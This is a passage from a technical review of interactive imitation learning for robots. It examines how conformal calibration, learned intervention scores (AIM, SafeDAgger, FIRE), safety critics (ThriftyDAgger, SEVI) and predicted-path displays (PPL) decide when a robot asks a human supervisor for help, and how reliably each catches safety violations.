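3. Sort these n values from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a tolerated false-alarm rate α, say 10%, and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k is 18.
5. Use the k-th lowest value as the threshold.

If the next successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. That score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. This holds for any scoring method, good or bad.

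The "n + 1" matters for small samples. Without it, an engineer with ten attempts might use the ninth-lowest value, which gives a 2 in 11, or 18%, chance of a false alarm. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector that represents a scene as a graph of objects, omits this correction and therefore treats its error level as approximate. Agia adds that the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give a higher or lower false-alarm rate.

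The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. Römer and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of about 10% in all their tests, but the alarm based on velocity-field disagreement went off in 34% of successful attempts on LIBERO-Plus, where the cameras and lighting had changed.

None of the five steps uses a failed attempt, so the procedure cannot limit misses. An engineer could replace the score with one random number per attempt and still get 10% false alarms, while missing 90% of failures. Agia acknowledges that his calibration does not guarantee that failures will be detected, and that no method could guarantee this without data on failures or assumptions about unfamiliar situations. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) also calibrate their method, FIPER, on successes. FIPER raises an alarm only if two scores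 both cross their thresholds. This keeps the limit on false alarms, but FIPER misses every failure that only one score detects.

### A limit on misses

To limit misses, an engineer has to calibrate on violations instead. The engineer sorts the scores from N recorded violations and chooses a tolerated miss rate ε. The threshold is the j-th lowest score, where j is (N + 1)ε rounded down, and the robot asks for help when its score is at or above the threshold. By the same ranking argument, a new violation of the same kind has a probability of at most ε of scoring below the threshold. Since j must be at least 1, a 5% limit needs at least 19 recorded violations and a 1% limit needs at least 99.

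In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), Luo, Zhao and colleagues (not the group behind RLIF) calibrated warning systems for drivers and for robotic grasping in this way, using unsafe situations from a simulator. As in Agia's case, the limit holds on average over calibration sets. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter alternative, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which chooses the threshold so that the limit holds with high probability for the calibration set actually collected.

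*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version for robots. A person watches a robot's attempts and stops any that become unsafe, and the computer stores the state at which each was stopped as an error state. During later runs, the system raises an alert when the robot comes within r of any error state. To set r, the researchers measure the distance from each error state to its nearest neighbour among the others, and choose a high-ranking value from these distances.

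In simulation, a quadcopter whose controller had no information about four obstacles crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 recorded crashes and a tolerated miss rate of 20%, the system stopped flights when it raised an alert, so none of 50 test flights ended in a collision. Over 20 repetitions with 500 test flights each, the share of flights that crashed without an alert stayed within the predicted limit. With 25 crashes, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 26, or 3.8%.

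A pure novelty score, calibrated on the same crashes, raised an alert when the quadcopter was far from all recorded safe states. It stayed within the same limit on misses but raised many false alarms, because new starting positions were often far from earlier safe flights. The best version compared the distance to the nearest crash with the distance to the nearest safe state. Calibration on violations therefore sets the miss rate, and the quality of the score determines the number of false alarms. In the invented run, a 5% limit on misses based on all 20 violations would put the variance threshold at the lowest violation's score, which is also the median score of the safe steps, so the robot would again ask for help about half the time.

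Several conditions make such a limit hard to maintain while a robot is learning:

- **The recorded violations must include the missed ones.** If the robot logs a violation only when its own rule requests help, every logged score is already above the old threshold. Someone has to watch all the attempts for a while, or a simulator has to record the collisions.
- **Every kind of failure must appear in the data.** Feldman and colleagues left out crashes from one side of the room. By their formula, if half of all later crashes happen on that side, a 5% limit worsens to 77%, and in their tests the miss rate rose almost that steeply. When both kinds were in the data, it stayed near 5% even though their frequencies changed.
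- **The policy must stay the same.** When the controller planned its flights around the flagged region, collisions fell only from 52% to 32%, because the quadcopter now hit the corners of obstacles outside that region. With a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the old calibration would have allowed unflagged crashes in at most 5.2% of flights. A novice that retrains on corrections probably changes in a similar way, since it learns to avoid the errors it asked about and keeps the others.
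- **The alert must come early enough.** An alert at the error state itself counts as a success in the proof. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state several steps before the failure instead.

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, also treat missed collisions as the main safety statistic and insist that training data include failures. They report that their predictor missed 14% of collisions in simulated household tasks, compared with 21% for a simpler predictor, but they don't prove an upper limit on the miss rate. The comparison is hard to interpret because they report that random scores missed 88% of collisions, even though they say they set every threshold to catch 90% on validation data, which should leave about 10% missed.

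### Calibration while the robot learns

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, recalibrate during each run, so their method does not need a fixed policy. Their algorithm, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval of half-width q around the robot's action and adjusts q whenever an expert action arrives:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\frac{\gamma_t}{p_t}\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha).$$

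Here err is 1 if the expert's action falls outside the interval and 0 if it falls inside, α is the share of actions allowed to fall outside, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving an expert action at that step. The full method adjusts the upper and lower halves of the interval separately. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, an action outside the interval widens q by 0.045, and one inside narrows it by 0.005. The robot asks for help when the interval is wider than a hand-tuned threshold.

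In a simulated cup-moving task, the expert suddenly switched to a different goal. The share of steps with expert control rose from about 20% to 60% under ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% under EnsembleDAgger, whose networks would not be expected to disagree about the old goal. ConformalDAgger then learned the new goal faster. When the expert kept the same goal, or only the robot's starting position changed, the two methods performed about equally well.

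ConformalDAgger guarantees that, over a long enough run, the expert's action falls outside the interval at about 10% of steps, but it does not limit how many of those steps are violations. In a run of 1,000 steps, about 100 could fall outside the interval, including all 20 violations. The interval's width also depends only on the expert actions received so far, not on what the robot currently sees. If the robot has matched the last hundred expert actions it received, the interval is narrow, and a lorry in the road does not widen it until another expert action arrives.

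Asking for human input at random can reach some of the missed violations. In Zhao and colleagues' hardware experiment, where a robot arm wiped a whiteboard, the interface asked the human for an action with a probability of 20% at any point, whatever the robot's uncertainty. In the invented run, random requests at that rate would add about 188 to the original 60 and would label 1 or 2 of the 8 missed violations on average. Random requests are a poor way to prevent accidents, but their labels would be a fair sample of the steps where the robot's uncertainty did not trigger a request, which an engineer needs to estimate how many violations the rule misses.

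## Can the robot learn from interventions when to ask?

Lowering a threshold doesn't help if the violations have the same variance as ordinary steps, so some researchers replace the variance with a different score. Each recorded expert action can be compared with what the novice would have done in that state, and a network can learn from many such comparisons where the novice tends to go wrong. The network's score doesn't depend on whether the copies of a policy agree, so it can be high even where they all do.

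### Two predecessors

This idea is older than the variance test. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a classifier to predict whether the novice will deviate from the expert. Steering values run from −1 to 1, and a difference above 0.05 (a squared difference above 0.0025) counts as a deviation. About a fifth of the initial training examples exceeded this threshold.

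In each round, the novice drives until the classifier predicts a deviation, and then the expert drives. The algorithm adds only the flagged states, labeled with the expert's actions, to the dataset and retrains both the novice and the classifier.

The test used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with a hand-written program as the expert. After learning only from demonstrations, the novice drove poorly alone but perfectly with the classifier, which gave the expert control 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds, the novice drove perfectly alone. In another run, the classifier predicted deviations one second in advance, with similar results. One second is still less than the 1.5 seconds the human needed to look up and react in the lorry example.

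The definition of a deviation compares only steering, which leaves a large gap. If the expert would brake for a stopped lorry while the novice drives on, and both keep the wheel straight, the difference is zero and the classifier learns that the state is safe. Zhang and Cho note that engineers can choose another measure of error.

Data selection is harder to fix. If the classifier wrongly approves a state, the algorithm discards that state, so neither network learns from the mistake. Zhang and Cho expect the classifier to cope better with new states than the novice, partly because telling a crowded road from an empty one is easier than driving. In their sample images, it seemed to flag mainly other cars and sharp bends. But it works from the novice's internal summary of the camera image, so it can't use cues the summary omits.

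Ablett and colleagues object that SafeDAgger needs an expert who can label any state on demand, which a human can rarely do. In their system, FIRE, a second network scores how closely each of the robot's steps resembles an expert's. The robot asks for help after β consecutive steps score below 0.5, where β starts at 20 steps, or two seconds.

Human feedback then adjusts β. A false alarm raises it by 1, and a failure that the robot did not warn about and the human had to stop lowers it by 3. With a human watching, β should settle where false alarms are about three times as common as misses. If nobody is watching, misses go unreported, but the robot still learns of its false alarms whenever it stops and asks. β can then only rise, so the robot asks less and less.

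Ablett and colleagues compared FIRE with the variance of ten policies on three simulated manipulation tasks. Each score was better in some cases, and it was generally reasonable to raise an alarm when either one did. But the warnings could come late. On the hardest task, which lasted eight seconds, the predictions were right more often than not only when β was at least 50 steps, so a warning could come no earlier than about five seconds into the attempt.

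### How AIM scores an action

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) of Cai and colleagues learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A high score means the expert would probably intervene. AIM needs only one scoring network, so the robot doesn't have to train several copies of its policy.

Training starts with one or two drives in which the expert watches and takes over when necessary. For each state in the human buffer, the algorithm looks up the expert's action $a_h$ and calculates what the current novice would do, $a_r$. It then minimises

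$$J^{\text{AIM}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(s,a_h)+1)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(a_r,a_h)\,(Q(s,a_r)-1)^2\bigr],$$

where f is 1 if the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a tolerance ε, and 0 otherwise. The loss pushes the score of the expert's action towards −1 and the score of a deviating novice action towards +1. When the novice learns to act like the expert, its action no longer counts as a deviation, and its score should fall because it is close to an action labelled −1.

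Suppose the expert braked fully for a lorry, with steering and acceleration of (0, −1), while the current novice would coast on with (0, 0). The squared distance is 1, well above a tolerance of 0.1. If the network gives braking a score of −0.2 and coasting a score of 0.1, the loss for this state is

$$(-0.2+1)^2+(0.1-1)^2=0.64+0.81=1.45.$$

For simplicity, this example assumes that training can change the two scores separately. One gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the score for braking to −0.36 and raises the score for coasting to 0.28, which reduces the loss to about 0.93. Later updates keep moving the score for coasting towards 1 as long as the novice would coast there.

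A second loss carries the scores back to earlier steps. It is a temporal-difference loss, a standard tool of reinforcement learning that makes the value of one step consistent with the value of the next:

$$J^{\text{TD}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here s′ is the next state, γ is 0.99 and $\hat Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the scoring network. This loss covers the robot's own steps as well as the expert's.

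Suppose the novice in the example also coasted one step earlier, where coasting scored −0.3 and no expert action was recorded. If 0.28 is the highest score in the lorry state, the target for the earlier step is 0.99 × 0.28, or about 0.277, and a gradient step of the same size raises that step's score to about −0.18. Once the score at the lorry reaches 1, the targets are 0.99 one step earlier, 0.90 ten steps earlier and 0.61 fifty steps earlier, provided no other label interferes. The robot can therefore ask for help before it reaches the state where the expert had to act.

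As printed, the formula uses the highest score of any possible next action, even one the novice would never choose. A car can swerve off almost any road, so this could raise the scores even on clear roads and make those roads harder to tell from blocked ones.

### When control changes hands

The robot asks for help when its score is above the 95th percentile of scores for states in the novice buffer. If the buffer holds 1,000 states, 50 of them have scores above this threshold. The algorithm recalculates the threshold during training, using the actions that the current novice would take.

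During an intervention, the novice retrains after every expert action. The expert hands back control once the squared distance between the expert's and the novice's actions is at most ε, the average squared distance over the human buffer. If the buffer held four states with squared distances of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.30, ε would be 0.10.

The published algorithm sets ε after the first supervised drives and includes no later update. If it recalculated ε after every correction, the difference in some state would nearly always be above the average, so the network would keep learning that some novice actions were deviations, however small the differences became.

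The quality of the data also depends on when control returns to the robot. *AutoIntervene* (2026) compared automatic with manual switching on seven manipulation tasks. Its system returns control once the robot's state and proposed action again resemble the demonstrations, which keeps the recording focused on the failure and the recovery. After two rounds, the average success rate had risen by 49.1 percentage points and was higher than with manual switching.

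### Success after 2,000 expert-involved steps

Cai and colleagues tested AIM in MetaDrive with a budget of 2,000 steps at which the expert has to watch or act. Every step of a human-gated method counts toward this budget, but for a robot-gated method it is mainly the steps during requests that count. The results are averages over five training runs, with the best saved policy from each run tested on 50 drives.

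| Method | Success rate | Share of route completed | Expert actions | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network expert | 0.84 | 0.93 | – | – |
| AIM | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1,900 | 7,700 |
| PVP (human-gated) | 0.62 | 0.77 | 400 | 2,000 |
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 0.61 | 0.78 | 900 | 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.60 | 0.54 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.58 | 0.73 | 2,000 | 9,500 |
| AIM without the temporal-difference loss | 0.57 | 0.75 | not reported | not reported |
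| Copying demonstrations only | 0.33 | 0.62 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

AIM came close to the success rate of its expert. It drove about twice as many steps as EnsembleDAgger, but extra driving can't explain its lead over ThriftyDAgger, which drove even more steps with about the same number of expert actions. The comparison with PVP depends on how much of a burden watching is for the expert. PVP's expert watched all 2,000 steps but acted at only about 400 of them, so PVP had far fewer labels to learn from.

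AIM's advantage over the variance-based methods came from its temporal-difference loss. Without it, AIM's success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.57, slightly below ThriftyDAgger's. The paper gives no spread for the 0.57, but the drop is much larger than the standard deviations of the other interactive methods, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.09. In this test, the robot therefore needed to learn which earlier steps led to an intervention, in addition to learning from labels of −1 for expert actions and +1 for novice actions.

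EnsembleDAgger reports that 60% of drives succeed and that the average share of the route completed is 0.54. These results can't both be right if they come from the same drives. A car that reaches its destination has completed the whole route, so the average must be at least 0.60, even if all the other cars stay at the start. Differences between training runs can't explain this, because in each run the average share completed must be at least as high as the success rate.

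Cai and colleagues don't comment on the mismatch. The 0.54 seems most likely to be a reporting error, because EnsembleDAgger's average return (the simulator's overall driving score) was 267, and methods with returns between 250 and 275 completed 73% to 82% of the route. If the 0.54 is correct, the success rate must be lower than reported, and AIM's lead is larger.

AIM also did best in MiniGrid, a simulated grid of rooms where the agent must open a series of doors to reach a goal. Its success rate was 0.63, compared with 0.42 for ThriftyDAgger, 0.38 for EnsembleDAgger and 0.78 for the expert. AIM needed about 400 expert actions, a fifth as many as the variance-based methods. This is evidence of efficient learning, but it isn't evidence of safety because nothing in these rooms can harm the agent.

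Cai and colleagues also plot a lower safety cost for AIM in the MetaDrive test drives, but they give no numbers for it and don't count how many training violations occurred without a request for help under each method.

### States without an expert action

AIM has labels of −1 and +1 only for states in the human buffer, so it has no label for a missed violation. SafeDAgger and the variance test also lack a label in this case.

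Cai and colleagues answer that the temporal-difference loss extends the scores to states where the expert has not yet intervened. This works if an intervention follows. If a car clips a traffic cone and the expert takes over ten steps later, the step with the cone can get a score of up to about 0.90. But if the drive ends in a collision without a request, the loss has no labelled state to carry a score back from and no term for the collision. The score for that drive then depends on how similar its states are to labelled ones.

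The supervised drives at the start partly make up for this, because the expert watches them regardless of the robot's score. But AIM's rule uses at most two such drives, and if no car cuts in during them, the network may give the first cut-in a low score. Occasional random requests, as in the whiteboard experiment of Zhao and colleagues, would provide some of the missing labels, but AIM doesn't include them.

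### A percentile as a request rate

Cai and colleagues argue that AIM makes fewer requests as the novice learns to act like the expert, because its scores fall towards −1. But the threshold is a percentile of those scores, so it falls with them. If every score dropped by 0.5, so would the threshold, and the robot would ask in exactly the same states. If new states resemble those in the novice buffer, about 5% of them will trigger a request, however good the novice is.

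The percentile can also make the robot ask too rarely. If an untrained novice would act dangerously in 20% of its states, a threshold that only 5% of its states exceed would trigger too few requests. A long intervention may still cover several dangerous states, and in MetaDrive the expert controlled 24% of all steps.

The paper's toy road example is evidence against a fixed request rate. After 2,000 training steps, the robot asked for help only near the traffic cones and a roadblock. By 4,000 steps, it drove to the goal without asking, while ThriftyDAgger still made requests near the cones.

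Old states in the buffer could explain this. Suppose the buffer holds 5,000 states, and the 300 with the highest scores come from early drives when the car was in trouble. The top 5% is 250 states, all from those drives, so ordinary driving triggers no requests. After another 5,000 ordinary steps, the top 5% is 500 states, which must include 200 ordinary ones, and the robot would again ask in about 2% of ordinary states. The request rate of a fully trained novice over a long run would show whether this happens, but Cai and colleagues don't report it.

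The AIM paper criticises earlier methods for making engineers specify the desired rate of intervention. AIM's own 5% setting has a similar effect, although the rate can drift as the buffer fills.

### Deviation and danger

AIM's score predicts whether the squared difference between the novice's action and the expert's will exceed ε. If ε is 0.10, a steering error of 0.3 doesn't count, because its square is 0.09. This error may be harmless on an open road, but it could cause a crash between two barriers. Conversely, some deviations that exceed ε are safe.

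The expert's mistakes also get a label of −1, so some actions that AIM learns to trust may come just before a failure.

Cai and colleagues list their assumption that the expert is correct as a limitation. They also cite earlier proofs that a novice can recover the expert's policy, with a guarantee on its performance, if the expert intervenes at every deviation and the tolerance is small enough. AIM doesn't fully meet these conditions, because it sets the tolerance to an average, which may not be small, and the expert acts only when the robot asks.

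### Human supervisors

The labels fit the network expert unusually well because AIM labels deviations by the same distance rule that the expert follows when it takes over in the supervised drives. A person might intervene earlier because the car is going too fast, or later because the person is distracted. Cai and colleagues chose a network because experiments with people take a long time and vary greatly between trials, and list the lack of human tests as a limitation.

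Late interventions are a problem for learned scores as well as for policies that copy the recoveries. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out that the longer the delay, the harder it is to determine which action caused the intervention. AIM's temporal-difference loss would raise the scores of harmless steps before the takeover as well as the score of the step where the robot went wrong.

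Xue, An and Yan argue in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that a robot shouldn't imitate the timing of human interventions. In one MetaDrive drive they show, a detector trained on human takeovers asks for help at a safe step, probably because people had been overcautious near danger. An uncertainty-based detector misses a dangerous step in the same drive.

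In the AGSA system, the robot decides when to ask, and the human then judges whether the request was worthwhile and whether the latest intervention went better than the one before. A network uses both judgements to learn how asking or carrying on affects later steps. As in RLIF, the policy learns from a penalty rather than by copying the human's actions. AGSA applies this penalty to the step before each request.

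Xue and colleagues tested AGSA with college students who had little or no experience of MetaDrive, and added random control delays. After 20,000 steps, the policy trained with AGSA succeeded in 40% of its test drives. Policies trained with two human-gated methods succeeded in 17% and 19%, and those trained with EnsembleDAgger or with the detector that imitates human takeovers never succeeded. AGSA needed human involvement at about 40% of the steps, compared with 87% for EnsembleDAgger.

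AGSA also had the lowest safety cost during training of the human-in-the-loop methods, at 51 compared with 55 for EnsembleDAgger. Safety cost reflects collisions and departures from the road, and AGSA improved it much less than it improved success. In the test drives, AGSA's policy had a safety cost of 5.78 per drive, compared with 1.92 for the policy from the imitating detector, though AGSA's policy probably also drove much further.

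These methods differ in how they train the policy as well as in when they request help, so the driving test can't isolate the effect of better requests. Xue and colleagues came closer in a simulated experiment that kept AGSA's policy training and replaced only its rule for requesting help. With an ensemble-based rule, the average score fell from 94 to 81 for a hopping robot, from 118 to 18 for a two-legged walker and from 87 to 22 for HalfCheetah.

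The result supports the earlier concern about combining a variance test with a penalty for the step before each request, since the penalties then follow disagreement among the networks. However, the simulated "human" used the tasks' rewards and learned value functions to judge AGSA's requests and interventions. The ensemble had no such feedback, which may explain part of AGSA's lead. The direct judgements also cover only the requests that AGSA made, not the dangerous steps at which it kept going.

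### Learning from the effect of past help

A robot can measure some signs of trouble, such as stalled progress, without any expert action. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate a robot's progress through its task, and the robot asks for a takeover based on trends in this estimate over two timescales. The paper presents this method as an alternative to detectors that need retraining or recalibration whenever the policy changes.

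*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) also considers whether a human is likely to be useful. The robot explores unknown terrain and sometimes gets stuck, and a remote operator can help by placing a waypoint on the map. A network learns from 134 recorded simulated runs when to alert the operator. Its inputs are the robot's recent movements, the area explored and a map of nearby obstacles.

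The network learns by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data without trying out new behaviour. At each step, the robot gets a reward of +1 if it has explored new ground and −1 if it hasn't. An alert followed by an intervention and further progress earns

$$r=1+\frac{10}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where Δ is the increase in explored area. An increase of 1 square metre gives a reward of 8.3, and even a tiny increase gives just over 6. If the intervention leads to no progress, the reward is −1. If nobody responds, the alert earns +1 when the robot stays stuck and −1 when it gets going by itself.

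The network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention. These predictions shape what the network learns but don't directly trigger alerts. In the user study, the robot mostly sent alerts when it was unlikely to make progress alone, and among those cases it sent more when help was likely to work.

Progress after an intervention might have happened anyway, so the reward could overstate the value of help. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 randomly chosen simulated states with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

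Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors to test the alerts. Each completed three ten-minute sessions while also checking images of objects the robot had detected. One session had no alerts, one used the learned alerts and one used fixed rules, such as sending an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in over 12 seconds.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
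|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The participants thus received fewer alerts, and more of those alerts led to progress. Their trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between the sessions. Most participants were novices, so experienced operators might benefit less. The study didn't compare these alerts with alerts based on ensemble variance.

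Because the robot can measure explored area at every step, it also gets a reward when nobody intervenes. AIM has no comparable signal for those steps. But explored area is a poor guide to safety, since a robot driving towards a hole explores new terrain all the way to the edge. Jiang and colleagues don't report collisions or falls, and their logs don't allow a reliable comparison of alerts for different types of failure.

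## Can the robot predict a violation before it happens?

Ensemble variance and AIM's score assess the novice's action. A robot can instead estimate the action's outcome, such as a finished task, a collision or a dropped object. Sensors can often record these outcomes with no human present, so even a missed violation can become a training example.

### Novelty or a low chance of success

ThriftyDAgger, a baseline in several of the experiments above, already did this in 2021. Hoque and colleagues kept the variance test but argued that it overlooks familiar situations with little room for error, such as moving a fork towards someone's mouth. They also considered distance from the expert's action a flawed measure of risk because it ignores how precise the action has to be.

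Their risk estimate comes from a network Q that learns how likely the robot is to reach its goal. For a step from state s to state s′, the network's output for s is trained towards

$$y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal state}\\ \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where π is the novice policy and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The risk of an action is 1 − Q(s, a). The training data include the robot's own steps as well as the human's.

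The robot asks for help if either the variance or the risk is above its threshold. The risk estimate is only reliable near states it was trained on, and the variance test is meant to cover the rest. Control returns to the robot when its action is close to the human's and the risk has dropped below a stricter threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds stops control from passing rapidly back and forth.

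Engineers choose a budget α, the share of steps at which the robot should ask, and the algorithm sets both request thresholds so that a share α of the states the robot has visited lies above each. It sets the thresholds for returning control at the average squared distance between the two actions and the median risk. With a budget of 1% and 10,000 visited states, 100 states exceed the variance threshold and 100 exceed the risk threshold. If no state exceeds both, the robot would ask in 200 states, twice the budget. Like AIM's percentile, the budget controls how often the robot asks, not how dangerous a state must be before it asks.

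The original results were strong for their time, but they measure task performance, not safety violations. In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. Compared with the next best method, the robots performed 80% better and the people did 58% better at their own task. After training, robots that could still ask for help completed every attempt at a simulated task and at a cable-routing task on physical hardware.

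ThriftyDAgger needs a way to recognise success and examples of both successful and failed attempts. It doesn't need an expert's action for every state. But it will miss violations that don't prevent success. If an arm knocks over a glass and then puts the bowl on the plate, the network learns that knocking over the glass led to the goal. In the VLN-SAFE navigation tests, more than a third of every agent's successes included contact.

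The discount causes another problem in long tasks. With γ at 0.99, a state 100 steps from a certain success has a Q of 0.37, so its risk is 0.63. If the robot fails 30% of the time from a state 10 steps from the goal, that state's risk is only 0.37. A threshold based on rank would flag the harmless early state first.

### Predicted violations and missing evidence

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, predict violations directly. Their robot learns by reinforcement learning, and when it proposes a dangerous action, a recovery policy takes over instead of a human. That policy learned from 150 to 200 recordings per task of a person steering the robot to safety when it was close to failing. The robot could use the same prediction to call a human, although Shithil and Liu did not try this.

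Each recorded step has a label c, which is 1 if a violation has occurred and 0 otherwise. A network called a safety critic learns to predict

$$y=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a').$$

A recorded violation therefore also raises the predicted risk of the steps before it, much as AIM's temporal-difference loss spreads scores from an expert's intervention back to earlier steps.

The critic outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β, from which SEVI calculates the risk and the epistemic uncertainty:

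$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

Here m is the network's estimate of the risk on a log-odds scale, ν reflects how much evidence supports that estimate, and α and β describe the noise. During training, a penalty of |z − m|(2ν + α), where z is the target in log-odds, discourages high values of ν when the estimate is far off. One pass through the network gives both the risk and its uncertainty, so SEVI doesn't need an ensemble to estimate uncertainty, but it does use two critics and takes the higher risk and the higher uncertainty.

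The recovery policy takes over if either the predicted risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. For plugging a USB connector into a motherboard, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. If m is 0.8, the risk is 0.69 and the recovery policy takes over. If m is −1.4, the risk is only 0.20, so the outcome depends on the uncertainty. With β = 1, α = 3 and ν = 5, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the robot may continue. If ν is 0.5 instead, the uncertainty is 1.0 and the recovery policy takes over.

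One of the paper's experiments helps explain why a robot needs both predicted risk and uncertainty. Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of the same kind of failure, in which the robot got stuck in a narrow space between ports. Critics trained on more recordings had lower uncertainty there. A critic trained on 200 recordings should predict a high risk with little uncertainty, so a rule that used uncertainty alone could let the robot get stuck again. A rule that used risk alone could fail in situations without data, where the predicted risk has little to support it and may be low by chance.

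Both signals can still fail at the same time. If a dangerous state looks like many recorded safe ones, the critic can misjudge it while the uncertainty stays low. The uncertainty is also a network output fitted to recorded steps, so training does not determine its value for inputs unlike any of those steps.

The researchers tested SEVI on two simulated tasks, pulling the middle block out of a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg, and on USB insertion with a real arm. Depending on the task, they counted dropped objects, jams, excessive force and entries into forbidden areas as unsafe events. The table gives the average number per training run.

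| Rule during training | Block | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| Risk alone | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| Risk or uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 |

Across the three tasks combined, the combined rule led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. The nut task accounts for more than half of the events, and its reduction relative to risk alone was only 14%. On the real robot, the reduction was 53%, and the final policy's success rate rose from 66% to 83%. The robot still had about 15 unsafe events in each three-hour session.

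Shithil and Liu also tested the critics separately, on recorded attempts with known violations. This comes closer to counting missed violations than most of the earlier tests do. The next table shows the share of unsafe attempts that each detector missed, first in familiar conditions and then after changes such as a moved camera or unfamiliar objects.

| Detector | Block | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
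| SEVI | 8% / 27% | 34% / 52% | 18% / 43% |
| Ensemble of five safety critics | 14% / 37% | 61% / 66% | 18% / 57% |

The networks in this ensemble predict violations, so its results don't directly measure how well disagreement between policies would predict them. But a detector trained on labelled violations missed between a quarter and a half of them when conditions changed.

In this detection test, on the USB task in changed conditions, the critic raised false alarms in 36% of safe attempts when it used risk alone and in 9% when it also used uncertainty. Adding a second reason to raise an alarm cannot remove alarms that the risk test already raises, so the risk threshold or something else in the scoring must have differed between the two versions. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The benefit of adding uncertainty in this test is therefore unclear, although using both also did better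 in repeated trials on the real robot, which kept the thresholds fixed.

SEVI needs recorded failures, someone to mark where each real failure began, and demonstrations of recovery. It also needs 50 successful and 50 failed attempts per task to set the thresholds. It cannot learn about harm that its labels leave out. For example, if the robot bends a cable without entering a forbidden area or pressing too hard, c stays at 0.

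A robot with only a few possible actions can do without the recovery policy. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict the chance of a violation soon after each possible action and rule out actions whose predicted risk is above a limit. If this rules out every action, the controller picks the one with the lowest predicted risk. The predictor still needs recorded violations, and the controller can allow a dangerous action if the predictor underestimates its risk.

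### A forecast for a human who is watching

A single risk value doesn't show what is about to go wrong. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces PPL, a method that instead shows a human supervisor the robot's predicted path. PPL is human-gated, unlike AIM, which the same researchers also developed.

Once a second, a program predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action. The screen shows the predicted path as a row of dots, and the human takes over if the path leads into another car or off the road. This lets the human intervene while the car is still safe.

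Early intervention creates a gap in the data, however. The recorded corrections come from safe states, and the robot learns little about the dangerous ones further along the path. PPL fills this gap with an assumption: if the human prefers action $a_h$ to the robot's action $a_n$ now, the human would also prefer it in the next L predicted states. For each of these states $\tilde s_i$, it adds the loss

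$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s_i)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s_i)\bigr),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant (unrelated to SEVI's β). The loss falls as the policy makes the human's action more likely relative to its own. PPL also trains the policy to imitate the human's actions in the states where the human actually took them.

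The choice of L is a compromise. Suppose the car is drifting towards a barrier and the human steers gently away, at −0.2. A fifth of a second later, −0.2 is probably still about right. After a full second of drifting, the car might need −0.8 and hard braking, so copying the gentle correction to that state would teach the wrong action. But a very small L leaves out the states where the danger is greatest.

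Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the novice performs than the human. Under their assumptions, the difference is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}.$$

Here $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ is the error from copying actions to states where the human might have acted differently, $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the mismatch between the states in the preference data and those the novice visits, and ε is the remaining training error. A larger L increases $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ and reduces $\delta_{\text{dist}}$. In MetaDrive, success was highest at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds, and fell when L was much larger.

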